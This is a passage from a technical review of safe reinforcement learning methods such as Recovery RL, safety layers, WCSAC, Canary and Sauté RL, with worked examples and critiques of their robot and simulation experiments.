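Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the method on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs and the game Pacman, using between 10 and 20,000 samples per action in each state. Their robust shields met the required safety level whenever one could be constructed, but on a slippery version of Pacman, small samples left too much uncertainty to construct any. Shields built from simple estimates often earned high rewards but frequently fell short of the required safety level with small and medium samples. As the samples grew, rewards under the robust shields approached those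 under a shield with exact knowledge.

Each safety evaluation used only 15 episodes, so one unsafe episode changes the result by almost 7 percentage points. The data also came from a simulator, where the researchers could try every dangerous action repeatedly. Collecting such data on a real machine would itself cause harm, but a guarantee based on simulated data applies to the real machine only as far as the simulator matches it. Even a large sample can't rule out an outcome that has never occurred, so the designer has to know which outcomes are possible or assume that every possible outcome has at least some minimum probability.

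*ProSh* (2025) estimates the remaining risk without a model, using a neural network called a backup critic. The formal guarantee depends on the critic's accuracy, and the theory mainly covers environments where each action has only one possible outcome. The critic is probably least accurate at the start of training, so the paper suggests a safety margin that adapts as the critic improves.

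## Recovery RL, which learns to predict danger on a physical robot

A shield needs a model of the environment, and nobody has one for a robot arm that observes its surroundings through a camera. Recovery RL instead learns to predict danger from recorded violations. In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) give the example of a robot learning to take a carton of milk out of a fridge. If it knocks the carton over, someone has to clean up before the robot can continue, so violations during training also slow learning.

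### Learning from staged violations

Before training, the designer records the robot breaking the constraint under controlled conditions. The recordings don't have to show the robot doing its task. For the navigation tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues placed the robot at random positions and steered it into the nearest obstacle.

Recovery RL trains two neural networks on these recordings. A *safety critic* estimates the danger of an action in a given state, and a *recovery policy* learns to choose actions with a low estimate. A separate task policy learns only to maximize reward. At each step, the task policy proposes an action, and the robot carries it out if the critic's estimate is no higher than a threshold $\varepsilon_{\text{risk}}$. Otherwise, the recovery policy chooses the action. All three networks keep learning from new experience.

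The cost $c_t$ is 1 in a state that violates the constraint and 0 otherwise, and a violation ends the episode. The critic learns to satisfy

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t) = c_t + (1-c_t)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\;\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big].$$

If the robot is already in violation, the value is 1. Otherwise, it is the expected value one step later, multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ between 0 and 1. A collision therefore also raises the estimated values of the states recorded before it. If a collision is certain, the value is $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ one step before it and $\gamma_{\text{risk}}^2$ two steps before. With a discount factor of 1, the critic would estimate the probability that the episode ends in a violation.

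In their main experiment on a physical robot, Thananjeyan and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.55 and a threshold of 0.05. With an accurate critic, four possible proposals would turn out as follows:

| What would follow the proposed action | Critic's value | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Certain collision 5 steps later | $0.55^5 = 0.0503$ | Recovery policy |
| Certain collision 6 steps later | $0.55^6 = 0.028$ | Task policy |
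| 10% chance of a collision 1 step later | $0.1\times 0.55 = 0.055$ | Recovery policy |
| 10% chance of a collision 2 steps later | $0.1\times 0.55^2 = 0.030$ | Task policy |

The threshold and the discount factor determine how early the recovery policy takes over. It reacts to a violation that is certain to happen $k$ steps ahead only if $\gamma_{\text{risk}}^k > \varepsilon_{\text{risk}}$. The settings Thananjeyan and colleagues chose give two to eight steps of warning, depending on the task.

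When the recovery policy takes over, Recovery RL records the outcome as if the task policy's proposed action had caused it. Alshiekh and colleagues considered this option, among others, for shields. The relabelling lets the task policy learn that some proposals lead to a detour. Without it, the robot rarely completed its task.

### Simulations and a surgical robot

Thananjeyan and colleagues ran Recovery RL ten times on each of six simulated tasks. In four, an agent had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls, using only camera images in one case. In the other two, a gripper had to lift a red block without toppling the blocks around it, and one of these tasks added a moving arm to avoid.

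Recovery RL compared its method with an unconstrained learner and five safe learning methods, which used penalties or Lagrange multipliers. Four of the five had the same kind of critic as Recovery RL, pretrained on the same recordings. The comparison therefore mainly tests whether it is better to use a danger estimate to replace actions or to penalize the policy.

Replacing actions worked better. Thananjeyan and colleagues measured performance by the ratio of total successes to total violations during training, after adding 1 to each. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. In the basic block-lifting task, it had the most successes and the fewest violations, but only when the recovery policy planned ahead with a learned model of the robot's movements. A simpler recovery policy without such a model did much worse on both block-lifting tasks.

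The ratio doesn't limit the number of violations, though. An agent with 100 successes and 10 violations scores about 9.2, while one with 200 successes and 20 violations scores about 9.6. Recovery RL did not have the fewest violations on every task, and with the moving arm it had fewer successes than the best competing method.

The physical experiments used the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot with expensive, delicate arms. The robot had to move the tip of its instrument to within 2 millimetres of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles, using only images from an overhead camera. Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with an unconstrained learner and a Lagrangian method, training each three times. Recovery RL's ratio of successes to violations was about three times that of the next best method, and it generally had more successes and fewer violations than both. It also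 did better in a second task, where the robot had to stay out of an invisible zone.

These experiments are encouraging but small. Each method had only three runs, so one lucky run can change the result considerably. The comparison also omitted the four other safe methods. Finally, the violation counts depend on the accuracy of a neural network that detected whether the robot was touching an obstacle.

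### How many violations the method has to see first

For the main experiment on the physical robot, Thananjeyan and colleagues recorded 6,000 steps before training, 649 of which violated the constraint. For the simulated tasks, they recorded between 8,000 and 20,000 steps, with 363 to 3,466 violations. The count of violations during training excludes all of these. The method therefore moves some of the harm to an earlier stage, where a person can supervise it and choose gentle ways of breaking the constraint.

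Recovery RL may need far fewer examples than this. For the basic block-lifting task, Thananjeyan and colleagues recorded 20,000 steps, but the method still did well with 1,000. If the share of violations stayed the same, those 1,000 steps contained only about 18 violations. Performance dropped considerably with fewer steps. It was much worse without any pretraining, while freezing the critic and recovery policy during training did less damage, so most of the benefit came from pretraining.

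More examples don't guarantee safe training. *Bresa* (2025), a related method for robots in frequent contact with their surroundings, used 50,000 recorded steps containing 6,034 violations. In a simulated maze, it still averaged 148 violations over 500 training episodes, compared with 261 for its baseline. These averages cover only the best three of 12 runs.

### Correcting an action instead of replacing it

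Recovery RL discards a risky action. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) earlier proposed changing the action only as much as necessary. This method suits systems with a measurable quantity that must stay below a limit at every step, such as the temperature in a data centre.

A small neural network learns how strongly each part of the action affects this quantity. If $\bar c(s)$ is the current measurement and $a$ is the action, the predicted next measurement is

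$$\bar c(s') \approx \bar c(s) + g(s)^{\top}a,$$

where the network computes the sensitivities $g(s)$ from the current state. The prediction can depend on the state in complicated ways, but it is always a straight-line function of the action. A *safety layer* then finds the action closest to the proposed action $\mu$ that keeps the prediction within the limit $C$. The solution is a short formula:

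$$a^* = \mu - \lambda\,g(s), \qquad \lambda = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\bar c(s) + g(s)^{\top}\mu - C}{g(s)^{\top}g(s)}\right).$$

Suppose the temperature is 24 degrees, the limit is 25, and the agent sets two controls with sensitivities of 2 and 1. If it proposes a value of 1 for both, the predicted temperature is 27. The excess is 2 and $g^{\top}g$ is 5, so $\lambda = 0.4$ and the corrected action is (0.2, 0.6), which brings the prediction to exactly 25. The layer reduced the first control more because it has a stronger effect.

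Like CPO, the layer computes its multiplier $\lambda$ from scratch each time, but for every action instead of every policy update.

Dalal and colleagues trained the prediction network on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task. An episode ended if the agent broke the constraint, so this data may contain violations too. They then tested the layer on four simulated tasks in which a ball or a spaceship had to stay within walls. In ten runs per task, the layer prevented every violation in the test episodes that followed each training episode. Penalizing the agent for getting close to the walls never achieved this at any of the six distances they tried. The layer also sped up learning, because crashes no longer cut episodes short.

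These tasks suit a method that looks only one step ahead. Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that the problem may be unsolvable when actions have long-term effects. To allow for momentum, they made the layer intervene before the ball or spaceship reached a wall. In the spaceship tasks, this margin was 0.05 units in a corridor 1 unit wide. A heavier vehicle would need a larger margin. It would take 2 metres to stop from 2 metres per second if its brakes slowed it by 1 metre per second each second. The formula also assumes that only one limit matters at a time, which may not hold in a narrow gap between two walls.

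Later methods still make small corrections but use more elaborate predictions. *CAPSULE* (2026) combines several models that are linear in the action and reports fewer violations than its baselines in simulation. *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) corrects actions using control barrier functions, which restrict how a system may approach the edge of its safe region. On a real H1 humanoid robot, this reduced violations from 10.04 to 0.80 per second. However, the robot was running a finished policy, so the experiment did not test safety during learning.

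### Counting unsafe events during hardware training

In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) counted unsafe events over entire training sessions on a physical robot. A Franka robot arm had to pick up a USB connector and insert it into a slot without pressing too hard or touching protected areas of a motherboard. They trained each method in three separate three-hour sessions.

SEVI builds on Recovery RL but also estimates how reliable the critic's prediction is. Alongside the estimated risk, the critic outputs three numbers, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which give the uncertainty

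$$\sigma^2_{\text{epi}} = \frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}.$$

The number $\nu$ represents the strength of the evidence. If $\beta/(\alpha-1)$ is 1, the uncertainty is 0.1 when $\nu = 10$ and 0.5 when $\nu = 2$. For the USB task, the recovery policy takes over if the estimated risk reaches 0.65 or the uncertainty reaches 0.45. An action with an estimated risk of only 0.2 can therefore trigger the recovery policy if the critic was trained on too little similar data.

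The table shows the average number of unsafe events per session, with standard deviations, and the success rate of the final policy. SERL is a software system for training robots on hardware, and soft actor-critic (SAC) is a common learning algorithm.

| Method | Unsafe events in three hours | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|
| SERL, no safety mechanism | 56 ± 7 | 71% |
| SAC, no safety mechanism | 49 ± 4 | 61% |
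| SAC with a penalty on cost | 37 ± 6 | 70% |
| Recovery with an ordinary critic | 35 ± 3 | 68% |
| SEVI, using only estimated risk | 32 ± 5 | 66% |
| SEVI, using risk and uncertainty | 15 ± 4 | 83% |

The ordinary critic with a recovery policy, the closest equivalent to Recovery RL, did hardly better than a simple penalty. Predicting danger helped much only when the robot also avoided actions whose danger it couldn't judge. This caution didn't hold back learning, as SEVI also had the highest success rate. In one representative session, its recovery policy took over less often as the task policy improved.

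Even so, SEVI had an unsafe event about every 12 minutes, and Shithil and Liu state that it can't guarantee zero violations. SEVI also needed considerable preparation. People steered the robot through 200 recoveries from near-failures, and Shithil and Liu used 50 successful and 50 failed runs to set the thresholds. Those 50 failures alone outnumber the roughly 45 unsafe events in SEVI's three training sessions.

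*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) relied on a cautious starting policy from a simulator instead of staged failures. Its method, SOOPER, trained a remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres, making 60 decisions per second. Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then returning to the starting policy. If the total reaches the cost limit, the starting policy takes over immediately.

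For example, suppose the limit is 25 and the car has already accumulated a cost of 10. Ignoring discounting, the car may take the proposed action if the pessimistic estimate is 12, because the total is 22. If the learned model is less certain and the estimate rises to 16, the total is 26 and the starting policy takes over. The check tests whether the backup could still keep the cost within the limit after the proposed action.

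In five runs, the car's average cost stayed within the limit throughout training, and its final reward was about twice that of the starting policy. This is the strongest result on hardware here, but it concerns average cost, not individual collisions. The accompanying safety proof requires a starting policy that meets the limit under every plausible model of the car, and it assumes that the learned model's uncertainty estimates are reliable. *Real-DRL* (Mao, 2025) trained a real four-legged robot with a similar arrangement, in which a controller based on a physics model takes over to keep the robot safe.

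### When the critic is wrong or too late

In Recovery RL's obstacle-avoidance experiment on the physical robot, the recovery policy was inactive during every violation. The critic had failed to predict any of them. The critic keeps learning during training, so each missed violation can improve its later predictions, but only after that violation has occurred.

Unfamiliar conditions make such errors more likely. Shithil and Liu tested their critics on the USB task with distracting objects and different cable positions. The ordinary critic detected 51 percent of failing runs, down from 58 percent under familiar conditions, and SEVI's critic detected 57 percent, down from 82 percent. SEVI's main advantage in the changed setting was fewer false alarms.

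Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, explain that a learned safety estimate with a small average error can still label a dangerous state as safe if the arrangement of obstacles is rare, because the estimate can be wrong in either direction. They train their network so that its errors tend to overestimate danger.

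*Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (2026) describes a similar problem with a simulated hopping robot. The robot switched to a backup policy based on a learned estimate, with a target success rate of 99 percent. Switching reduced failures but did not reach the target, probably because the robot visited states unlike those in the training data. Checking actions by simulation can avoid this problem if an accurate simulator is available. In two Safety-Gymnasium tasks, *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reported no violations with a valid filter that simulated what would happen next, but some with a filter that relied on a learned estimate.

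Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous actions but also interrupts more safe ones. For SEVI, Shithil and Liu report that changing both thresholds by 20 percent altered the success rate on the USB task by less than 5 percent. They don't report how the change affected the number of unsafe events, which matters more for safety.

In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) offer a way to choose a threshold with a known error rate. Their system warns when the robot's state is within a set distance of a recorded failure. In one test with a simulated quadcopter, they used 25 failures and chose the distance so that the system would miss at most 20 percent of future failures on average. With 25 examples, the lowest miss rate they can guarantee is 1 in 26, or about 4 percent. But the guarantee assumes that future failures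 come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. A policy changes during training, so a threshold chosen beforehand can become unreliable.

Even with a perfect critic, the recovery policy can take over too late. Suppose a vehicle needs eight steps to brake and uses the physical robot's discount factor of 0.55 and threshold of 0.05. When the vehicle is seven steps from a wall, a collision is certain, but the critic's correct value is only $0.55^7 = 0.015$. The recovery policy takes over at five steps, too late to prevent the collision. For it to take over at eight steps, the threshold would have to be about 0.008, and then even a 2 percent chance of a collision at the next step would trigger a recovery.

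A larger discount factor also gives earlier warnings. But Thananjeyan and colleagues found that if it is too large, high risk estimates spread across so many states that the critic can no longer separate safe states from unsafe ones.

In the basic block-lifting task, the recovery policy was already active in more than 95 percent of violations. It had either taken over too late or chosen the wrong actions. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that the robot could call a human supervisor when recovery is difficult to learn, which would help only if the call came early enough for the person to respond. *SafeExplorer* (2026), which reduces a simulated robot's falls during training, also warns that its recovery controller can fail and that physical robots still need emergency stops and human supervision.

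## Training against costly episodes with WCSAC, Canary and Sauté RL

Recovery RL and the safety layer check one action at a time. But an episode's total cost can also be too high, even when the policy meets a limit on average cost. For example, the 90/10 policy from the first section has a cost of 0 in 90 out of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Three methods are designed to rule out such policies. WCSAC uses a bell curve to estimate the cost of the worst episodes, Canary limits the probability that an episode's cost exceeds the limit, and Sauté RL gives the agent a running measure of how much cost it may still incur. None of them simply averages the worst episodes observed, because a training batch contains so few.

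### Two episodes out of twenty

The obvious way to constrain the worst tenth of episodes is to replace a batch's average cost with the average over its highest-cost tenth. If an algorithm collects 20 episodes per update, that average uses only two of them.

With the 90/10 policy, the number of high-cost episodes in such a batch varies by chance. In about 12 percent of updates, the batch contains none, so the estimate is 0 and the policy looks perfectly safe. Another 27 percent of batches contain exactly one, which gives an estimate of 50. The remaining 61 percent give the correct value of 100. The estimate is therefore noisy, and its average of 74 is too low.

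The algorithm must also work out which actions raised the cost, and the 18 lower-cost episodes contribute nothing to a gradient based on the tail. In *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) measure this noise by the relative variance, the variance of an estimate divided by the square of the true value. For the CVaR of the worst fraction $\varepsilon$, estimated from $N$ episodes, this scales as $1/(\varepsilon N)$. Estimating the CVaR of the worst fiftieth as accurately as that of the worst tenth therefore takes about five times as many episodes.

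The violation rate is no easier to estimate. If 2 percent of episodes exceed the limit, about two-thirds of 20-episode batches contain no violation, and the standard error of the observed rate is about 1.6 times the true rate. Larger batches would help, but 200 full-length episodes take 200,000 steps, and the robot would run all of them under a policy that might be unsafe.

### A bell curve for the tail

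Qisong Yang and colleagues introduced Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic (WCSAC) in 2021. It builds on soft actor-critic, which reuses stored experience, and learns the mean $\mu$ and the variance $\sigma^2$ of the cost still to come. If $C'$ is the discounted cost from the next step onwards, the cost from the current step is $C = c + \gamma C'$, and its square is

$$C^2 = c^2 + 2\gamma\,c\,C' + \gamma^2 C'^2.$$

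Averaging both sides gives a rule for updating the mean squared cost one step at a time, much like the usual rule for the mean cost. The variance can then be calculated from the mean cost and the mean squared cost. Both low-cost and high-cost episodes contribute to these estimates.

WCSAC then assumes that future cost has a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve. For the worst fraction $\alpha$, this gives

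$$\mathrm{CVaR} \approx \mu + \frac{\phi(z_\alpha)}{\alpha}\,\sigma,$$

where $z_\alpha$ is the point that a standard bell curve exceeds with probability $\alpha$, and $\phi(z_\alpha)$ is the height of the curve there. For the worst tenth, the factor in front of $\sigma$ is 1.755. The 90/10 policy has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 30, so the formula gives about 63. The true value is 100.

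Under a limit of 25, an estimate of 63 still counts as a violation, but the calculated excess is 38 instead of 75, so a penalty that grows in proportion to the excess builds up about half as fast. Under a limit of 70, the estimate would satisfy the constraint, and the penalty would not push the policy to change.

The formula can also overestimate the average cost of the worst episodes. If only 1 percent of episodes cost 100 and the rest cost nothing, the worst tenth averages 10, but the formula gives about 18 and makes training too cautious. The bell curve is least reliable for rare violations. In two simulated tasks, Tangri and Calliess found policies whose cost limit was typically 6.1 and 5.0 standard deviations above the average cost. Under a bell curve, the chance of exceeding such limits would be around one in a billion and one in ten million, respectively. The observed rates were about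 two million and 30,000 times higher.

In *BCPPO*, Hou, Chen and Rui (2026) reproduced WCSAC and compared it with six other methods on five simulated tasks. They replaced the usual costs with a small cost for large actions plus an occasional spike. After a million steps, WCSAC had the lowest cost of the seven methods on the Goal task, but its return was about zero. On Hopper, its return was 3,129, close to the best method's 3,498, and its cost was about a ninth of that method's. On Ant, its return was negative and its cost was six times the next highest. Because this was a reproduction with modified costs, the results are weak evidence about the original method.

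### Cantelli's inequality

Canary, Tangri and Calliess's method, makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. The designer chooses a probability $\varepsilon$ with which an episode may exceed the limit $d$. Canary enforces this through Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with mean $\mu$ below $d$ and variance $\sigma^2$:

$$\Pr[C \ge d] \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + (d-\mu)^2}.$$

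The right-hand side is at most $\varepsilon$ whenever

$$\mu + \sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}-1} \le d.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the limit must be at least 3 standard deviations above the average cost, and for $\varepsilon = 0.02$, at least 7. If the cost is normally distributed, 1.3 and 2.1 standard deviations are enough.

For the 90/10 policy and a limit of 25, the inequality gives $900/(900+225) = 0.8$, although only one episode in ten exceeds the limit. A designer who allows one in ten would accept this policy, but Canary would treat it as up to eight times too risky. Training then keeps lowering the mean or the variance, and gives up reward that the designer's requirement permits.

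No bound based only on the mean and variance can be tighter if costs may take any value. But the distribution that reaches 0.8 here has a cost of −50 in a fifth of its episodes, and hazard steps can't produce negative costs. If costs are never negative, at most 40 percent of episodes can reach 25, whatever the variance, because a larger share would raise the mean above 10.

The next table shows how strict the constraints are. For policies whose episodes each cost either 0 or 100, it gives the largest share of cost-100 episodes that each constraint permits.

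| Constraint, with a limit of 25 | Largest permitted share of episodes costing 100 |
|---|---|
| Average cost | 25% |
| At most one episode in ten above the limit | 10% |
| Average of the worst tenth | 2.5% |
| Average of the worst tenth, Gaussian formula | 1.8% |
| At most one episode in ten above the limit, by Cantelli's inequality | 0.7% |
| Every episode | 0% |

For rare hazards like these, lowering the limit on average cost to 2.5 would also guarantee that at most one episode in ten reaches 25, and it would be less restrictive than using Cantelli's inequality. The inequality is more useful when every episode has some cost, as with energy consumption. To keep the chance of using 150 units of energy below 2 percent, a limit on the average alone would have to be 3 units, which might be too little for the agent to move at all.

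Canary reduces the sampling problem on these same tasks. Tangri and Calliess show that its relative variance grows like $1/(fN)$, where $f$ is the share of episodes with any cost. If every episode uses energy, $f$ is 1 and all 20 episodes in a batch contribute. For the 90/10 policy, $f$ is 0.1, so Canary depends on the same two costly episodes as a direct estimate of the worst tenth.

The proof also assumes that costs do not vary too much relative to their average. Suppose each episode has a 1 in 50 chance of costing 100 and otherwise costs 1. About two thirds of 20-episode batches contain only episodes that cost 1, so their measured variance is zero.

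### Predicting the variance of the next policy

Canary uses the update of Constrained Policy Optimization, which predicts a new policy's average cost from advantages at single steps. A variance is not a sum over steps, but the squared total cost can be written as one. Without discounting, if $y_t$ is the cost accumulated before step $t$,

$$C^2 = \sum_t \big(c_t^2 + 2\,y_t\,c_t\big).$$

The first hazard step in an episode adds 1 to the squared cost, while the twentieth adds 39. Canary includes the running total in the state so that the policy can become more careful as the total grows. It also trains an extra critic for the squared cost.

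Canary keeps CPO's recovery step for policies whose average cost is too far above the limit. If the average can meet the limit but the policy still can't meet the Cantelli condition, Canary reduces the amount by which the policy violates that condition. It optimizes reward only when it can satisfy both the limit and the condition.

Tangri and Calliess extend CPO's worst-case bound to this update. Let $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ be the largest average advantages, in absolute value, for cost and squared cost in any state. They prove that after an ordinary update

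$$\Big(\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}-1\Big)\sigma^2-(d-\mu)^2 \le K\Big[\Big(\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}-1\Big)\alpha_2 + 2d\,\alpha_1 + \tfrac{2\alpha_1}{\varepsilon}M\Big], \qquad K=\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The left-hand side is zero or less when the Cantelli condition holds, and $M$ is the previous policy's average cost plus $\alpha_1/(1-\gamma)$.

With the settings used earlier for CPO ($\delta = 0.01$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\alpha_1 = 0.1$), $K$ is about 1,400. Under a limit of 25, the middle term alone permits an excess of 7,000, while $(d-\mu)^2$ can be at most 625 for a safe policy. The bound also leaves out estimation errors. In their experiments, Tangri and Calliess did not discount costs, which makes $K$ infinite. The evidence for safety during training therefore has to come from the measurements.

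### What Canary achieved

Tangri and Calliess trained each method 30 times on three simulated tasks, allowing 2 percent of episodes to exceed the task's limit. In EcoAnt (limit 150), a four-legged robot runs forward on a limited battery. PointGoal (limit 100) is a navigation task with hazards, and IcyLake (limit 5.5) is a grid of 16 tiles, some of them icy.

They compared Canary with ordinary PPO and three constrained methods: CPO with a cost of 1 for every episode above the limit; CPPO, which adds a CVaR penalty to PPO; and CVaR-CPO, which combines a trust region with a critic that learns the whole distribution of costs. Each cell below gives the share of episodes above the limit, the share of runs that kept this figure at or below 2 percent, and the return.

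| Method | EcoAnt | PointGoal | IcyLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 0.2%, 100%, 81 | 1.1%, 87%, 4.0 | 1.6%, 87%, 0.67 |
| CPO | 3.0%, 0%, 203 | 6.0%, 0%, 12.1 | 4.1%, 7%, 0.96 |
| CPPO | 4.8%, 3%, 48 | 4.5%, 47%, 7.3 | 35.4%, 0%, 1.0 |
| CVaR-CPO | 3.8%, 0%, 123 | 1.5%, 87%, 6.4 | 2.0%, 53%, 0.93 |
| PPO | 69.4%, 0%, 1,321 | 51.2%, 0%, 69.0 | 30.8%, 0%, 1.0 |

Canary had the lowest violation rate on every task, and its rate also fluctuated least. On EcoAnt, where every episode has a cost, no other method kept more than 3 percent of its runs within the requirement. On PointGoal, CVaR-CPO matched Canary's share of safe runs. Tuning probably doesn't explain Canary's advantage, because Tangri and Calliess tuned only CPPO.

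However, these figures cover only the second half of training. In a separate test on IcyLake with a limit of 15, the violation probability stayed around 35 percent before it fell. Dropping from 30 to 10 percent took about 20,000 steps regardless of $\varepsilon$, so a stricter setting did not make the policy safe any sooner.

On EcoAnt and PointGoal, Canary earned only about 6 percent of PPO's return. It also failed to meet its Cantelli condition on average in all 60 runs on these tasks, with typical margins of 6.1 and 5.0 standard deviations instead of the required 7. Actual violations were still mostly below 2 percent because the inequality is so conservative. Canary stops optimizing reward when a single update can't satisfy the condition, which may explain part of the lost return. On IcyLake, 22 of the 30 runs ended inside the Cantelli limit and could have earned more reward without exceeding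 it.

### An allowance the agent can see

Sauté RL (short for "safety augmented") avoids estimating a tail. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, instead change the environment so that an ordinary learning algorithm has a reason to keep every episode within the limit. The agent observes its remaining allowance $z_t$, which starts at $d$ and shrinks with each cost:

$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma}, \qquad z_0 = d.$$

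In their experiments, Sootla and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 1 for this calculation, so each hazard step uses up one unit of the allowance. Once the allowance falls below zero, a fixed penalty replaces the agent's normal reward at every step until the episode ends.

A policy that sees its remaining allowance can take a shortcut through a hazard early on and a detour later, when little is left. In a test with a double pendulum, removing the allowance from the agent's observations made it use less of the limit and do its task much worse. Removing it made little difference with a single pendulum, because each test started from nearly the same position and episodes had similar allowances left at any given time.

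If the penalty were infinite and some policy could avoid it, the best policy would exceed the limit with probability zero. A finite penalty only approximates this. For example, a shortcut that gains 5 units of reward is still worth taking if it has a 1 percent chance of a single penalty of 200. Very large penalties cause numerical problems, and in the double-pendulum test, penalties of 10,000 or more produced more outliers than a penalty of 100 did.

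The penalty also stays the same no matter how far an episode exceeds the limit, so an agent that has used up its allowance has no incentive to avoid further hazards unless doing so ends the episode sooner.

Sootla and colleagues recorded costs during training on a Car Goal task with a fixed hazard near the goal. They combined Sauté RL with the trust-region algorithm TRPO and compared it with CPO and Lagrangian versions of TRPO, one of which used CVaR. They describe their limits as the average cost of an unconstrained agent, which would be about 20 here. The 90% and 99% quantiles are the VaR for the worst tenth and the worst hundredth of episodes.

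| Method | Return | Mean cost | 90% quantile | 99% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO, no constraint | 2.96 | 19.88 | 52 | 68 |
| CPO | 2.91 | 16.75 | 53 | 73 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 2.91 | 16.65 | 51 | 64 |
| PID-Lagrangian | 2.91 | 13.72 | 48 | 83 |
| CVaR-Lagrangian | 2.72 | 1.02 | 0 | 39 |
| Sauté TRPO | 2.81 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |

The three methods with average-cost limits had mean costs below 20, but one episode in ten had a cost of about 50 or more. PID control lowered the mean the most of the three but also had the highest 99% quantile. The unconstrained agent averaged only about 20, so these methods had little to correct, and the comparison mainly shows how high the cost of individual episodes can be under an average-cost limit.

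Sauté TRPO kept at least 99 percent of episodes at essentially zero cost, and its return was only 5 percent below the unconstrained return. But its mean cost was 0.22. If at most one episode in a hundred had a cost, those episodes must have averaged 22 or more, so some probably exceeded the limit. The table also doesn't separate early from late training. Sootla and colleagues state that Sauté RL does not currently address violations during training, since an untrained agent can ignore the allowance it sees.

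On a robot-arm task with a cost limit of 10, Sauté TRPO used more of its allowance, with a mean cost of 4.5. Its 99% quantile was 9.1, compared with 10.9 for PID control and 17.4 for the CVaR version.

Because the limit is only the starting value of the allowance, it can also be changed without retraining. Sootla and colleagues trained agents on the double pendulum with limits drawn at random between 5 and 100. These agents stayed within limits of 40 and 80 better than agents trained only for a limit of 60.

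### Costly steps and uncertain predictions

Risk can also refer to single steps. Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, work with a family of risk measures of the form

$$\rho(Z) = \min_t\big\{t + \mathbb{E}[g(Z-t)]\big\}.$$

If $g(u)$ is $\max(u,0)/\beta$, this is the CVaR of the worst fraction $\beta$. The best $t$ is then the VaR, and any cost above it is multiplied by $1/\beta$. Lee and colleagues train PPO on an adjusted reward with $t$ and a Lagrange multiplier fixed, then update both and repeat.

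In their method, $Z$ is the cost of a single step, drawn from all the steps the policy takes. This works well for speed, where it restrains the fastest moments of a run, but it does not limit high-cost episodes. Over 100 full-length episodes, the 90/10 policy spends 1,000 of 100,000 steps in hazards. A policy that spends ten steps in a hazard in every episode has the same total and therefore, without discounting, the same risk by this measure. If each step costs either 0 or 1 and fewer than a tenth of steps are in hazards, the average cost of the worst tenth of steps is ten times the overall average, so the constraint amounts to a stricter limit on average cost.

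On four navigation tasks, Lee and colleagues' trained agents had no cost in their last ten episodes. Their returns were lower than unconstrained PPO's on Button (2.6 versus 24.3), Circle (39.2 versus 60.2) and Goal (13.6 versus 21.9), but higher on Push (2.4 versus 0.9). Ten episodes without cost are limited evidence, since a policy that enters a hazard in a quarter of episodes still has about a 6 percent chance of producing them. The results also don't include violations during training. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the step sizes need tuning and that the method takes more computation than ordinary constrained training, because each update of $t$ and the multiplier requires a nearly optimal policy.

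Hou and colleagues penalize uncertain predictions instead. Their method, BCPPO, trains five critics to predict average future cost and measures how much their predictions for an action vary. It converts this spread into a penalty using Bachelier's 1900 option-pricing formula, which gives the expected amount by which a Gaussian quantity exceeds a threshold. BCPPO sets the threshold a fixed number of standard deviations above the critics' mean, so the mean cancels and the penalty is a constant times the spread.

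Disagreement among the critics indicates a lack of data, not a risk of high cost. With enough data on the 90/10 policy, all five critics could estimate its average cost as 10, and the penalty would almost vanish. Hou and colleagues state that the penalty is neither a tail probability nor a safety guarantee. It also has no effect when the multiplier on average cost is zero, as it was in 99.9 percent of the logged updates on Ant.

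In the comparison that included WCSAC, no other method had both a higher average return and a lower CVaR than BCPPO on any task. BCPPO was at least as good on both measures in 13 of 30 pairings, but only three of these advantages were statistically clear on both. The CVaR estimates have the same sampling problem as training, because Hou and colleagues ran 20 test episodes per policy, so the worst 5 percent is the single highest-cost episode. Even so, 18 of the 175 trained policies met the average-cost limit but exceeded it in their worst test episode.

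### Caution and exploration

A constraint on the tail can discourage an agent from trying anything new. Suppose the robot tests an unfamiliar route in one episode out of 20 and incurs a cost of 60, while the other 19 episodes have a cost of zero. The average cost is 3, which is within a limit of 25. But the worst tenth, which is two episodes, averages 30 and exceeds the limit. A constraint on the worst tenth therefore penalizes the attempt, even if the robot would soon have learned to use the route safely.

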